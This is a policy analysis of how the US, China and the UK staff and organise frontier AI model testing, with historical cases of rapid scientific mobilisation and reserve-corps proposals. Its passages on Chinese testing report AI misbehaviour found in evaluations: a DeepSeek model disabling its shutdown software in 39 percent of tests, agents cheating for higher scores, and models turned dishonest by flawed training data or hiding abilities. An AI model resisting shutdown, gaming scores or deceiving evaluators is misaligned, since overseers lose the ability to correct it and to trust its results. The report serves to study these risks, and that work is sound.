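The Energy Department's supporters can point to its weapons experts and to Commerce's recent record. Commerce's center has lost two directors this year and stopped publishing its assessments. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American center, according to Transformer. But Commerce's record doesn't show that Energy would do better, because compulsory testing would give evaluators more access in either department, and the White House could stop Energy from publishing too.

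The argument for keeping the program at Commerce is that the department already does the work. It has agreements with five developers, and Transformer counts its team among the strongest technical groups in Washington. It also tests for dangers that nuclear weapons experts have no special knowledge of, such as a model escaping human control. Moving the whole program would interrupt that work, and the center might lose some of its few experienced evaluators.

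It seems better to keep the center in Commerce and pay the laboratories for tests that require secret information. The 2024 memorandum already divides most of the work this way, but the laboratories have little reason to give their share priority unless they are paid for it. If a laboratory specialist costs as much as one of the center's own employees, ten would cost $3.5 million a year, more than a third of the center's $10 million appropriation. Congress would therefore need to fund the laboratory work separately.

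## China's state-affiliated research institutes

China's ministries rely on research institutes, state-backed laboratories and universities to test frontier models. Staff at these institutions also write standards, advise officials and in some cases build their own models. This resembles the way the United States uses its national laboratories, except that China doesn't appear to have a central civil-service team that tests models and assigns work to the institutions.

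Claims about "safety" testing in China need some care, because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. Officials use it for both political control over a chatbot's answers and protection against cyberattacks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that parts of the state's approach are "fundamentally unsafe by the standards of freer societies". Many Chinese safety testers may therefore never work on the dangers that UK AISI was set up to study.

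### The institutes and their staff

Most of these testers are not civil servants. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a public institution, a body that a ministry sets up to do research or provide services. It can hire specialists on contract without the civil service examination, though the state still limits its permanent posts and total pay. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) are a newer kind of research institution, which governments fund but allow to recruit and set salaries more as a company would. This should help them compete for researchers, but no salary figures for their evaluators are available, so it is unclear how close their pay comes to that of Alibaba or ByteDance.

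| Body | Main sponsor | Part in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai's government | Publishes tests of named models for severe risks |
| CAICT | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Tests companies' models and issues certificates |
| BAAI | Beijing's government and the science ministry | Evaluates models and has worked with Singapore on red-teaming |
| Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI) | Beijing's government | Writes sets of tests and security tools |
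| CNCERT | Central government | Warns the public and companies about security flaws |

No count of AI evaluators or separate testing budget is available for any of these institutes, but author lists give a rough idea of team size. The Shanghai laboratory's latest report on frontier risks has 21 authors. *ForesightSafety Bench* (Tong, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a set of frontier-risk tests, also has 21 authors, and 20 of them list Beijing-AISI as an affiliation.

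Only one of those 20 lists Beijing-AISI as their only affiliation, while 17 also belong to the same laboratory at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, where the institute's director, Zeng Yi, is a professor. Sharing staff lets a new institute start work without waiting months to recruit. However, adding up the institutes' headcounts would count some people two or three times, and a new institute may add few evaluators to the national total.

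### An association without a testing team

In February 2025 several of these bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which presents itself as China's counterpart to UK AISI. It debuted in Paris alongside an international AI summit. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), the first comprehensive account of the association, found no sign of separate staff, research teams or a budget. The association's address and phone number belong to Tsinghua University, and its website appeared to exist only in English.

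The association's main job is to represent China abroad. China was initially left out of the international network of AI safety institutes, and DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) describes the association as a way for China to take part in international discussions. Some of its members, including CAICT, BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory, test models themselves, but the association doesn't. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, wrote that it was set up with government support, but Singer and colleagues could not establish which part of the government provided that support.

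The network structure let the government avoid choosing one institute over its rivals. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai had been competing to become the national institute, and China settled on an association that included many of them about 15 months after the founding of UK AISI. The association gave foreign officials a point of contact but gave China no new evaluators.

A standards group formed in 2026 may matter more for domestic testing. In March, TC260, the committee that drafts China's main AI safety standards, set up a working group on the subject. The group's chair is Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, according to AI Safety in China, a newsletter from Beijing-based Concordia AI. The four vice-chairs come from CAICT, CNCERT, a research institute of the police ministry, and the China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center. Zhou asked the group to anticipate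 frontier risks and explore ways for countries to recognize each other's test results.

### The Shanghai laboratory's frontier-risk tests

Shanghai AI Lab has published the most detailed Chinese tests of severe risks. Its *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covered seven areas: cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, persuasion, deception, uncontrolled AI research, self-replication and collusion between agents. It sorted models into green, yellow and red zones, with a yellow line as a warning and a red line for unacceptable risk. No model crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research.

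*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven areas. It tested 13 models, eight Chinese and five American. Seven were open-weight, including Kimi K2 and GLM-4.7, and six were closed, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

To test cyberattack skills, the team gave agents hacking puzzles in a sealed-off computer system, where they had to break in and find hidden text. It also expanded a test of complete attacks to 32 mock environments, 17 of them new and more complex. Agents quickly solved easy and medium puzzles but consistently failed those that required long planning or complex reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They tended to succeed on the first try or not at all, because they were bad at correcting their errors.

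That last finding may partly reflect weak elicitation, if the scaffolding gave the agents no good way to try again. The result also applies to models available in January 2026, which by Tarassenko's count were two or three generations old by the end of the year.

The other tests looked at how models behave as well as what they can do:

- Persuasion. Models tried to change each other's opinions in conversation. Recent reasoning models were much more persuasive than earlier ones, and a training method reduced the shift in opinion by up to 62 percent.
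- Deception. The team trained models on data that included some flawed examples. When these made up only 1 to 5 percent of the data, the models became dishonest on unrelated subjects too.
- Uncontrolled AI research. Agents built up their own memories and tools as they worked. Some learned to cheat for a higher score or reused unsafe tools, and reminders to be safe gave only superficial protection.
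- Self-replication. The team added a scenario in which an agent with limited resources faces a constant threat of being shut down.

The laboratory was open about its methods and quick to publish. It named every model, gave the size of most, and said it stopped adding models on January 31. The newest model it included, a version of ByteDance's Doubao, was dated December 28, seven weeks before the report came out.

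The choice of models has gaps, though. The report's description of its selection mentions DeepSeek, Llama and Mistral, but its table of the 13 models includes none of them. DeepSeek is one of China's most important developers, so omitting it makes the comparison much less useful to a Chinese regulator. The table also omits the laboratory's own Intern models, so the team avoids evaluating its own work, but someone else would have to test those models.

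The February update didn't repeat the biological and chemical tests. Outsiders can't tell whether Chinese weapons institutes run similar tests privately or, if they do, whether the Shanghai team sees the results.

### Certificates from CAICT

CAICT works more like a testing service. Companies register a model or product, and CAICT tests it and issues a certificate, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The 2026 tests were due in June and July. CAICT finds participants through an industry alliance, which gives its staff regular contact with the companies and practice testing many kinds of product, including AI phones and coding tools.

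In July 2025 it published results for 15 coding models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, rating two high risk, nine medium, three low and one "controllable". But it reports most results without naming the model. In 2025 it described a Chinese reasoning model whose rate of harmful answers rose by 200 percent under attack, but did not identify it, so anyone choosing a model could not tell which one to avoid.

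CAICT's tests have also covered less than its plans suggest. Its first benchmark, in 2024, included questions about power-seeking and hostility to humanity. But ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)* noted that the published results for the first quarter of 2025 covered only hallucination, when a model makes things up. A new version in February 2026 added deception, loss of control and dangerous misuse. The tests announced for the first half of that year covered only some of these new subjects, and AI Safety in China found it unclear when CAICT would test the rest.

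This may reflect priorities as much as a lack of skilled staff. According to AI Safety in China, in late 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank, apparently CAICT, ranked loss of control over very advanced AI as a medium-to-low priority because it considered this unlikely in the near term.

### How filing rules create work for testers

China's rules for public AI services create demand for a different kind of testing. 解, 任 and 周 (2026), in *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析*, a guide for companies from the law firm Han Kun, trace the rules to 2022. Since then, providers of recommendation algorithms that can shape public opinion or mobilize people have had to file the algorithms with the authorities and carry out a security assessment. A 2023 rule extended filing to tools that generate text, speech and images.

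Later in 2023, new measures on generative AI required providers of similarly influential services to file them too, through local offices of the internet regulator. Providers must first test the service, mainly for politically sensitive content. An app that just calls a model already on file needs only a local registration.

| Period | Services that completed national filing | Average per month |
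|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 446 | 37 |
| January–February 2026 | 48 | 24 |
| March–April 2026 | 72 | 36 |

China's generative AI registry had 748 entries by the end of 2025, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Later figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) and its next update bring the total to 868. Beijing accounts for about 30 percent of registered models, according to Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026).

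Nobody appears to have counted the testers behind these filings. If each service took one person two months to prepare, the 446 services filed in 2025 would have kept about 74 people busy all year. This estimate is a guess and leaves out tests on updated models and the officials who review the applications.

Some companies pay others to do the work. ChinaTalk's *Making Money in Chinese AI Safety* describes online vendors who promise to get a product through the process and more formal firms that sell safety testing. It puts the number of approved companies at more than 6,000, probably because it counts the wider register of algorithms.

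This market trains people in some skills that frontier evaluators need, such as writing large sets of questions, looking for prompts that get around safeguards and checking thousands of answers consistently. But a filing test rewards a model for refusing, so these testers get little practice at telling whether a model is refusing a task or is unable to do it. They would probably need several months of further training, much like the cybersecurity experts and engineers who join a Western institute.

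### Builders as testers

The best argument for China's approach is that people who build models know how they fail. Someone at the Shanghai laboratory who has trained a model can recognize when a badly chosen setting or a broken tool has caused a poor result, which a newcomer might blame on the model's lack of ability. The laboratory can also move researchers between building and testing models, which keeps their skills current without the constant turnover that short government contracts cause.

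The network can also respond quickly. In early 2026 OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, spread rapidly in China. The industry ministry's vulnerability database issued a warning on February 5, and CNCERT followed in mid-March. By about April, TC260 had drafted a guide to safe use, Beijing-AISI had released a tool for checking installations, and researchers from CAICT and two universities had found and fixed a flaw. None of them had to hire a new team first. But most of this work was ordinary software security, so it is little evidence of how fast the same institutes could judge whether a new model can help make a weapon.

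It is harder to show that Chinese institutes have easier access to models. Companies give CAICT products to test, and Chinese developers release many of their best models openly, so an institute can often download one and examine its internals. But the Shanghai laboratory's February tests used models that were already public. There is no published evidence that Chinese institutes regularly test leading models before release, though outsiders would not be able to see private arrangements.

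Groups with no state sponsor don't seem to get special access either. In October 2026 Fangcun AI, a company whose core members come from Tsinghua, ran 34 evaluations on a new DeepSeek model. It had to use the same public interface as any customer, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026). When warned of an imminent shutdown, the model disabled the software meant to shut it down in 39 percent of tests. That fell to 2 percent when the testers explicitly told it to allow the shutdown. Geo News said it was unusual for a Chinese group to publicly assess a Chinese model in this way.

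### Independence, disclosure and influence

The institutes' closeness to AI developers helps them but also makes their judgments harder to trust. Zhou both runs a laboratory that builds models and leads the group that drafts standards for them. CAICT depends on companies volunteering for its tests, and a company might not volunteer again if it expects to be named for a bad result. CAICT also tested DeepSeek's R1 jointly with Ant Group, which has its own AI business.

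The institutes also write policy reports with companies. Beijing-AISI led the writing of the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), with contributors from CAICT, Alibaba Cloud, Tencent and MiniMax. The report, which excludes military AI, examined 24 countries and found that most were weaker at evaluation and verification than at setting up institutions. That seems true of China, although the report doesn't rank countries.

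Chinese developers disclose little about their own safety testing. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine Chinese companies had released since 2021 and found safety results for only 31 of them, or 3.6 percent, according to *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* in The Indian Express. The total averages about 95 models per company, so it must include many minor versions that nobody would expect to come with a full report. More worryingly, SemiAnalysis found that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. The companies may have run such tests privately.

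Serious accidents could also stay private. Colville points out in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that since 2025 Chinese companies have had to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public. He adds that American law doesn't generally require public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents voluntarily. An evaluator at a Chinese institute might know about failures that no outside researcher has heard of, which would make the institute's private work better than its publications suggest.

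Analysts disagree about how much the institutes influence decisions. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts may be shaping leaders' views, and cite a Politburo study session in April 2025 that called for technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response. But they think the government backed the association mainly to take part in international discussions. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law later added a clause on AI but no new legal requirements, according to AI Safety in China.

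TC260 warns in its latest safety framework about models that deceive evaluators or hide their abilities, but SemiAnalysis found that the framework imposes no mandatory duties based on what a model can do. A high-risk rating from CAICT therefore probably wouldn't stop a release. Official concern may be growing, since Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had brought up loss of control and AI-related biological risks.

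### Comparison with UK AISI

Britain recruited for new posts and took nearly three years to build a team of more than 100 technical staff. China instead gave the job of testing to existing researchers. This approach is faster at the start, and a government with strong public laboratories could do the same within months. It becomes less useful as the work grows, because testing takes researchers' time away from building models or teaching, which the sponsor may value more.

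UK AISI is more independent of developers than China's institutes are, because it doesn't build competing models or sell certificates to developers. It still depends on developers for early access, so it has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Both countries' testers depend on their governments for money, but British researchers face fewer political limits on what they can say. The prime minister asked UK AISI to publish its letter warning him about AI. The public might never learn of an equally blunt warning that a Chinese institute could send its government.

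The Shanghai laboratory compares well with UK AISI on transparency, since both have published tests of named models and explained how they ran them. CAICT, the institute that most regularly tests Chinese companies' products, compares badly. It could publish the names of the models it tests after giving each company a few weeks to fix any flaws. Some companies would probably stop volunteering, so the ministry would have to make the tests compulsory for the largest developers.

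## How fast governments have mobilized scientists and engineers in past emergencies

China gave AI testing to researchers who already worked for the state. Governments without such people have sometimes had to assemble a team during an emergency. The MIT Radiation Laboratory, which developed radar for the US government in the Second World War, grew from 30 physicists in 1940 to almost 3,900 people by late 1945, according to the American Institute of Physics. By comparison, Britain built its AI testing team in peacetime and had just over 30 technical staff after nearly a year.

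### The Radiation Laboratory

In June 1940, as Germany invaded France, the engineer Vannevar Bush persuaded President Roosevelt to create the National Defense Research Committee (NDRC), a civilian body that would fund weapons research. Bush got the civilian members' agreement by telephone, according to the official history, *Scientists Against Time* (Baxter, 1968). The committee was formally established on June 27.

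The National Defense Research Committee (NDRC) had no power to run laboratories, but it could sign contracts with universities and companies. It first planned to let scientists work in their own laboratories. On August 29 it approved chemistry contracts with 19 institutions. They didn't wait for the paperwork, so work was well under way when the September term began. As the work grew, bringing scattered chemists together became harder, so NDRC later also set up central chemistry laboratories.

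Radar had a central laboratory from the start. American researchers wanted to use microwaves, short radio waves that show targets in finer detail, but had no vacuum tube that could produce strong enough pulses. In September 1940, British visitors showed them one that could, the cavity magnetron. The National Defense Research Committee's microwave committee voted on October 18 to recommend a laboratory at MIT. Research began on November 10, although the National Defense Research Committee and MIT didn't sign the contract until February.

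Ernest Lawrence, a Berkeley physicist on the microwave committee, did much of the early recruiting. In late October about 600 scientists were in Boston for a physics conference. At a lunch there on October 30, some two dozen recruits signed secrecy agreements and then heard what the laboratory was for. Isidor Rabi came from Columbia and brought two of his students. Recruitment through personal contacts continued the next year. ETHW's *Oral-History:Louis F. Moose* describes a teaching assistant at Berkeley who joined in May 1941 after his professor recruited him.

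Few of the first recruits were radar engineers. Many had worked on particle accelerators, which use similar high-frequency equipment, so they already had some of the skills they needed.

The physicists' first radar worked on January 4, 1941, eight weeks after research began, and picked up buildings across the Charles River. They had a lot of help from Britain, which had supplied the magnetron, and from five large companies, which developed other components. Edward Bowen, a British radar scientist, joined the staff and outlined the specifications for the first system. Collins's laser builders succeeded only after contact with people who had a working laser, and the physicists had similar contact with Bowen, who had already built airborne radar.

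Equipment usable in the war took much longer. Baxter writes that no American microwave set was in use by the end of 1941, almost 14 months after the laboratory opened. On April 1, 1942, a bomber with one of the laboratory's rushed early sets detected a German submarine from 11 miles away and bombed it. That was nearly 17 months after the laboratory opened and more than a year after the rooftop prototype.

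### How the laboratory grew

The Radiation Laboratory's staff rose from 450 to over 1,700 during 1942 and to 2,700 during 1943. Most of this growth came after America had entered the war and the laboratory had shown that its radar worked. At the peak in August 1945, only 1,189 of its 3,897 employees were scientists and engineers. The rest included technicians, draftsmen, mechanics and clerks. If the share was similar in early 1942, the laboratory had about 140 scientists and engineers after its first year. The number was probably higher, because the laboratory had started with physicists and added support staff later.

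Because MIT was the employer, the physicists didn't have to join the civil service. People on leave from universities received salaries based on their university pay, while those from industry got more. By 1942 the pay differences had caused enough resentment that the laboratory introduced merit raises.

The contract also helped when government money was late. In July 1941 Congress delayed the annual appropriations, so MIT's trustees guaranteed $500,000 for the salaries of key staff, and John D. Rockefeller Jr. personally guaranteed another $500,000. Congress soon provided the funds. Baxter concludes that in the long run NDRC was short of people, not money, the opposite of the American testing center's position today.

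### The National Roster

The government also tried to find scientists more systematically. In the summer of 1940, officials realized they had no organized source of information about American specialists, according to *O Cadastro Americano do Pessoal Científico e Especializado*, a Brazilian account of the roster that followed. The Civil Service Commission and the National Resources Planning Board set up this National Roster of Scientific and Specialized Personnel. Work had begun by mid-August, when the magazine now called Science News published *Great Roster of Scientists and Experts Now in Making* (1940).

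The roster's staff sent out questionnaires and recorded the answers on punch cards that machines could sort. On January 16, 1941, Roosevelt wrote to the roster's director, Leonard Carmichael, that he was glad the index was "working out so well", according to a Swann Galleries auction catalog. By then the Radiation Laboratory had been open for two months and had a working radar.

The roster came under the War Manpower Commission during the war. The online chart *The National Roster* (2021) describes the roster's purpose as supplying the federal government with facts about the staff and equipment of universities and industry. No reliable count of the people it placed in war research is available, so its contribution is hard to judge. It was of little use for the most urgent recruitment, because Lawrence and Rabi already knew whom they wanted. Its punch cards could identify people with physics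 degrees, but not those who would be good at an entirely new kind of work, and recruiters still had to persuade them to move to Boston.

NDRC had more success with a simpler list, which covered institutions instead of individuals. This suited a committee that worked through contracts. NDRC wrote to the heads of 725 colleges and universities, then asked the 50 with the best research facilities what they were exceptionally qualified to do. By early August 1940 it had a report on their staff and equipment, which was so useful that people called it "the Bible".

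The National Science Foundation later kept a National Register of scientists, originally as a pool to draw on in emergencies. Barisch (1964) reports in *Some results of the 1962 physics roster* that its value as a source of statistics had become more important than that purpose. A modern roster of AI experts could also become mainly a source of statistics if nobody ever calls on the people in it.

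### Bletchley Park

Britain began recruiting codebreakers before the Second World War. Alastair Denniston, who ran the Government Code and Cypher School, asked contacts at Oxford and Cambridge for suitable academics and listed those who would come if war broke out. Alan Turing, who had already had some training, reported to Bletchley Park on September 4, 1939, the day after Britain declared war. Another Cambridge mathematician, Gordon Welchman, recruited friends and former students.

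By early 1940 the codebreakers were reading some messages sent on the German Enigma machine. They too built on earlier work, by Polish mathematicians who had broken Enigma in the 1930s and shared their methods with Britain and France in July 1939.

Bletchley Park grew from about 200 people to roughly 9,000 by early 1945. Most were women, and many operated machines or kept the card indexes. Bletchley recruited mathematicians quickly through personal networks, but these did less to fill the clerical and machine-operating jobs. In October 1941 Turing, Welchman and two colleagues were so short of clerks and machine operators that they wrote directly to Winston Churchill, who ordered his staff to give them what they needed.

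Newcomers mostly learned by working beside experienced colleagues. British codebreakers needed more people who could read Japanese, so they opened a course in Bedford in February 1942. It trained students, many of them classicists, in about six months, although language specialists had expected this to take years. The course was short because it skipped most of what language students normally learn, such as conversation, and concentrated on reading military messages. An AI testing team could similarly train recruits for one type of test instead of the whole job.

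### The HealthCare.gov repair

HealthCare.gov, the US government's health insurance website, opened on October 1, 2013, and barely worked. Only six people enrolled on the first day. White House technology officials called engineers they knew or had heard were good. Within about three weeks a handful of outsiders had arrived, including Mikey Dickerson, who was on leave from Google. They joined the payroll of a contractor already working on the site, so they did not have to go through federal hiring.

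The newcomers set up monitoring to show which parts were failing and held short meetings twice a day to decide who would fix what. On December 1 the government announced that the site could handle 50,000 users at once and that fewer than 1 percent of its pages produced errors.

The website could be repaired in six weeks partly because most of it had already been written and the contractors had hundreds of engineers who knew its parts. The small team mainly had to find the worst faults and get the contractors to cooperate. It also helped that the team could see quickly whether a repair had worked. Evaluators who get a low score from a new model often have no such quick check. The repair is therefore better evidence of how fast a few outsiders could fix a testing team's broken software than of how fast they could judge a model.

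### From the Frontier AI Taskforce to UK AISI

In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for an expert taskforce, originally meant to help the country adopt safe AI. In September it renamed the group the Frontier AI Taskforce to reflect its role in evaluating risk, according to a ministerial statement on Parallel Parliament (2023).

The taskforce's chair, the technology investor Ian Hogarth, arrived in June. DSIT, the department that housed the taskforce, had roughly 1,500 civil servants, and only one, Nitarshan Rajkumar, was a frontier AI researcher. He had paused his PhD to join in April. In its first progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said that after 11 weeks its researchers had more than 50 years of combined experience, compared with Rajkumar's three. Hogarth (2023) put the total at 150 years by the end of October and said the research team's capacity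 had tripled.

Total years of experience are a poor measure of how much testing a team can do, because one professor can add more years than several young engineers. Later headcounts suggest that the team was still small in October. It took on 23 researchers between then and early February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, but had only just over 30 technical staff in May. Unless several people left, it probably had about ten in October. They would have had to average 15 years' experience to reach 150, so the total may have included advisers or part-time staff.

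The taskforce was staffed at first partly by people who kept their other jobs. Yarin Gal became research director but remained an associate professor at Oxford. Two founders of the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, came on secondment. Trail of Bits, a security firm, and ARC Evals, a nonprofit now called METR, agreed to work with the taskforce, which had 11 partner organizations by the end of October. Everyone had a deadline because Britain was to host the world's first AI safety summit on November 1 and 2.

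Hogarth also had unusually good access to the prime minister. He reported to both the prime minister and the science secretary, and his director, Ollie Ilott, came from the prime minister's private office. Leading AI companies had already promised access to their models, so recruits could expect to have models worth testing.

The taskforce announced no special exemption from government hiring or pay rules. It said it was subject to the usual Treasury spending controls, and that its appointees had to follow the department's conflict-of-interest policy and the standard rules on jobs taken after leaving. No pay scale from its first months is available, so the technical allowance that UK AISI now pays may have come later. In October 2023, according to Computer Weekly, the taskforce wrote that its hardest challenge was persuading leading researchers to join, and that it could compete "on mission"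 but not on pay.

The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. By early February 2024, less than eight months after Hogarth arrived, it had started testing models before their release. In May it published its first results, from April tests of publicly available models. The AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) says that even basic attempts to get around the models' safeguards succeeded. The institute published its first report on a model tested before release in November 2024, after evaluating Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with the American institute.

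| Date | Months since June 2023 | Researchers or technical staff |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | 0 | 1 |
| October 2023 | 4 | About 10 (estimate) |
| May 2024 | 11 | Over 30 |
| June 2026 | 36 | Over 100 |

The institute added a net of almost three technical staff a month in its first year and about the same over the next two. In September 2023 Hogarth planned to expand the team by "another order of magnitude". The team did grow roughly tenfold from its October 2023 size, but this took more than two years, and growth did not speed up as the institute became better known. By comparison, the Radiation Laboratory added about 100 people a month in 1942, perhaps 30 of them scientists and engineers.

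### The cases compared

The table counts from when each team began work, which makes the teams look faster than counting from the original decision would. Counted from the April announcement, the taskforce took about 19 weeks rather than 11. The Radiation Laboratory opened more than four months after NDRC was set up.

| | Radiation Laboratory | Bletchley Park | HealthCare.gov | UK AI taskforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
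| Trigger | Fall of France, then the magnetron | Approach of war | Failed launch | Rapid progress in AI |
| Start of count | November 1940 | September 1939 | Mid-October 2013 | June 2023 |
| First recruits | Briefed before opening | Listed before the war | Within about three weeks of the launch | Within 11 weeks |
| Staff at 3 months | About 30 physicists (month 1) | No reliable count | Emergency repair over | No headcount published |
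| Staff at 12 months | About 450 (month 14) | No reliable count | Not applicable | Over 30 technical (month 11) |
| Staff at 24 months | Over 1,700 (month 26) | No reliable count | Not applicable | No dated count |
| First useful result | Prototype in 8 weeks, attack on a submarine in 17 months | Some Enigma messages in about 4 months | Working site in about 6 weeks | Tests before release in under 8 months |
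| Main recruiters | Lawrence and other physicists | Denniston and university contacts | White House technology officials | Hogarth and his team |

In every case, the recruiters could approach good people directly instead of waiting for applications. Most of the first recruits could also help without starting an ordinary government career, by working for a university or contractor, taking leave or keeping another post. Each team could also use earlier work by other people.

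Senior political support also helped, mainly when something went wrong. Churchill overruled those who were denying the codebreakers clerks. Roosevelt left NDRC alone after approving it, and Bush thought this was one reason it worked well.

### Mobilizations that failed

These features may look important only because successful teams get official histories. Bush, who wrote the foreword to Baxter's book, mentions "blocked programs, and futile efforts" at NDRC and its successor, but these are much less well known than the magnetron. There are also few earlier American cases for comparison. *Organizing Crisis Innovation* (Gross and Sampat, 2020) describes the war as the first US emergency in which mobilizing science was a major part of the government's response.

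Germany is the most useful comparison because it had many excellent scientists. Its leaders expected a short war, so they left academic scientists to their peacetime research or drafted them. Hitler stopped basic research on radar in 1940, and it did not resume until 1942. The government then tried to organize its scientists better, and in 1943 the army released several thousand of them to laboratories. Baxter thinks German research became far more effective in the second half of the war, which suggests that the late start did as much damage as the poor organization.

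In early 1942, Japan set up a Board of Technology modeled on the US Office of Scientific Research and Development, NDRC's successor. It did little good because neither the army nor the navy would let it coordinate their research. Both distrusted civilian scientists and withheld information from them. The services gave small grants to individual scientists instead of contracts to universities, so large research groups couldn't form. They also built separate systems for identifying friendly planes, and neither could recognize the other service's aircraft.

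The failures in Germany and Japan support the idea that experts need freedom and close contact with the people who will use their work. They are weaker evidence about recruitment through personal networks, since finding scientists was not the main problem in either country. Both countries also had other troubles, including heavy bombing, which may have contributed to the failures. Baxter was also the official historian of the organization he praises.

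Tech Force is a better test of recruitment. It was slow to get people to work despite high-level political backing. It took open applications, then sent recruits through each agency's normal hiring steps. Such backing is therefore not enough if nobody removes the delays between choosing people and letting them start.

Recruiting through personal networks can make a team too uniform, because people tend to recommend colleagues who resemble them. The Radiation Laboratory's first physicists seem to have come largely from a few accelerator groups. This mattered little for radar, because tests could show whether it detected a plane. But a team that judges AI models could end up with people who learned their methods at the same two or three companies and share blind spots.

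### What was different in wartime

Patriotism made it much easier to recruit physicists in the 1940s. They could see that Germany was winning and that radar might help stop it. Some AI researchers feel similar urgency about dangerous models, but others doubt the danger or think they can do more to reduce it by working at a company.

Conscription probably made laboratory jobs more attractive to young scientists, but it could also take trained staff away. In spring 1944, draft authorities in Massachusetts demanded 50 men from the Radiation Laboratory. MIT's president, Karl Compton, protested that morale was at "an all-time low", and the laboratory kept the men only after Bush and his office intervened.

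Universities supplied most of the laboratory's scientists, and 69 academic institutions had people there by 1945. Many universities would have preferred to keep their staff, but the war had disrupted normal teaching and research, and their scientists could expect to return afterward. Universities today have less reason to give up their best AI researchers, and many of the people who know frontier models best work outside universities.

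The physicists did have better-paid alternatives in industry, but the difference was nothing like today's pay gap between AI companies and government.

Security procedures were also faster, at least at first. The recruits at the Boston lunch signed an agreement and heard the secret the same day, whereas a Top Secret clearance now takes five to eight months. A government could relax its rules in an emergency, but it would be taking a bigger risk than Bush and Lawrence did. They recruited from a small profession in which most of the leading people knew one another, while AI is a much larger and more international field.

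The companies' role has changed most. Bell Telephone Laboratories, General Electric and others built radar components, exchanged staff with the Radiation Laboratory and later manufactured its designs. Sharing staff freely made sense because the companies' interests largely matched the government's. A government can't borrow AI companies' staff as freely, because it needs to test those companies' own models.

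## Reserve corps and other standby arrangements

In a reserve corps, the government enrolls, vets and trains outside experts in advance, and they keep their ordinary jobs until it calls them up. Alastair Denniston had a less formal arrangement before the Second World War, when he kept a list of academics who would come to Bletchley Park if war broke out.

The US government appears to be preparing a reserve corps for AI. Wolfram (2026), in *Trump team accidentally leaks website for DOGE style AI emergency*, relays a Washington Sun report that OPM published a draft recruitment website on December 1 and quickly took it down. Members would be US citizens with security clearances who, in an emergency, would advise the Department of War on where advanced models are reliable and where they fail. An OPM spokesperson said staff had published the page in error, but that it reflected a summer order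 from President Trump to gather outside AI talent. The reserve's size and pay are not yet public.

### From enrollment to return

LawAI proposed a National AI Reserve Corps in 2025 and described most of the steps a reservist would go through. A program office would recruit specialists from companies, universities, nonprofits and FFRDCs, as well as independent researchers. LawAI considered four possible hosts: the White House, the Energy Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NIST. Homeland Security probably has the most experience with emergencies, but several researchers at frontier AI companies said they would be less likely to join a program it ran. The office should give applicants a practical test, such as finding the mistakes in an old evaluation. Otherwise, like the 1940 National Roster, it could end up with little more than a list of qualifications.

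The office would apply for a recruit's clearance as soon as it accepted them. A Top Secret clearance would still take five to eight months, but the delay would matter only if a crisis began before the clearance was granted.

Ethics lawyers would review recruits' shareholdings at the same stage. They could work out in advance which developers' models each reservist may test, but they would have to check again once they knew which companies a crisis involved. Reservists would be special government employees, with the usual limit of 130 days a year. Agencies can give this status to any number of people.

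Members would then train with federal agencies about twice a year in simulated crises, perhaps alongside big AI conferences that many of them already attend. Former officials told LawAI that civilian reserves are especially prone to poor coordination, because members come from different employers and may not know who is in charge.

In a crisis, agencies would send their requests to the program office instead of competing for the same people. But the office can't call anyone until someone reports the incident to the government. According to Townhall's *President Trump Names Jay Clayton As AI Czar* (2026), a group of senior officials called the Super Intelligence Force will review how agencies learn of AI breaches and failures. The group includes OPM's director and has 120 days to report, or until about the start of February 2027.

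LawAI suggests paying reservists ordinary federal rates while they serve. As special government employees, they could also keep their full salaries from their employers. They would have job protection like military reservists have.

Even after returning to their regular jobs, reservists can never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on while serving. MIT's lawyers interpret the rule more strictly and bar returning staff from any involvement in the same case. Under that interpretation, a professor who helped investigate an AI incident couldn't study it afterward.

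The table shows which delays a government can deal with before a crisis.

| Source of delay | Usual wait | With a reserve |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | About 3 months by a fast route | Over before the crisis |
| Top Secret clearance | 5–8 months | Over before the crisis |
| Badge, computer and accounts | A few weeks | Mostly over before the crisis |
| Conflicts of interest | Varies | Short check against the companies involved |
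| Leaving the current job | Notice period | Employer still has to release the person |
| Access to the model | Depends on the developer | No change |
| Understanding the incident and choosing tests | Depends on the incident | Somewhat faster after joint exercises |

A reserve brings in staff faster, but they may have no models to test when they arrive. The government would also have to negotiate access to closed models in advance and set aside enough computing power for a larger team.

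### The American proposals

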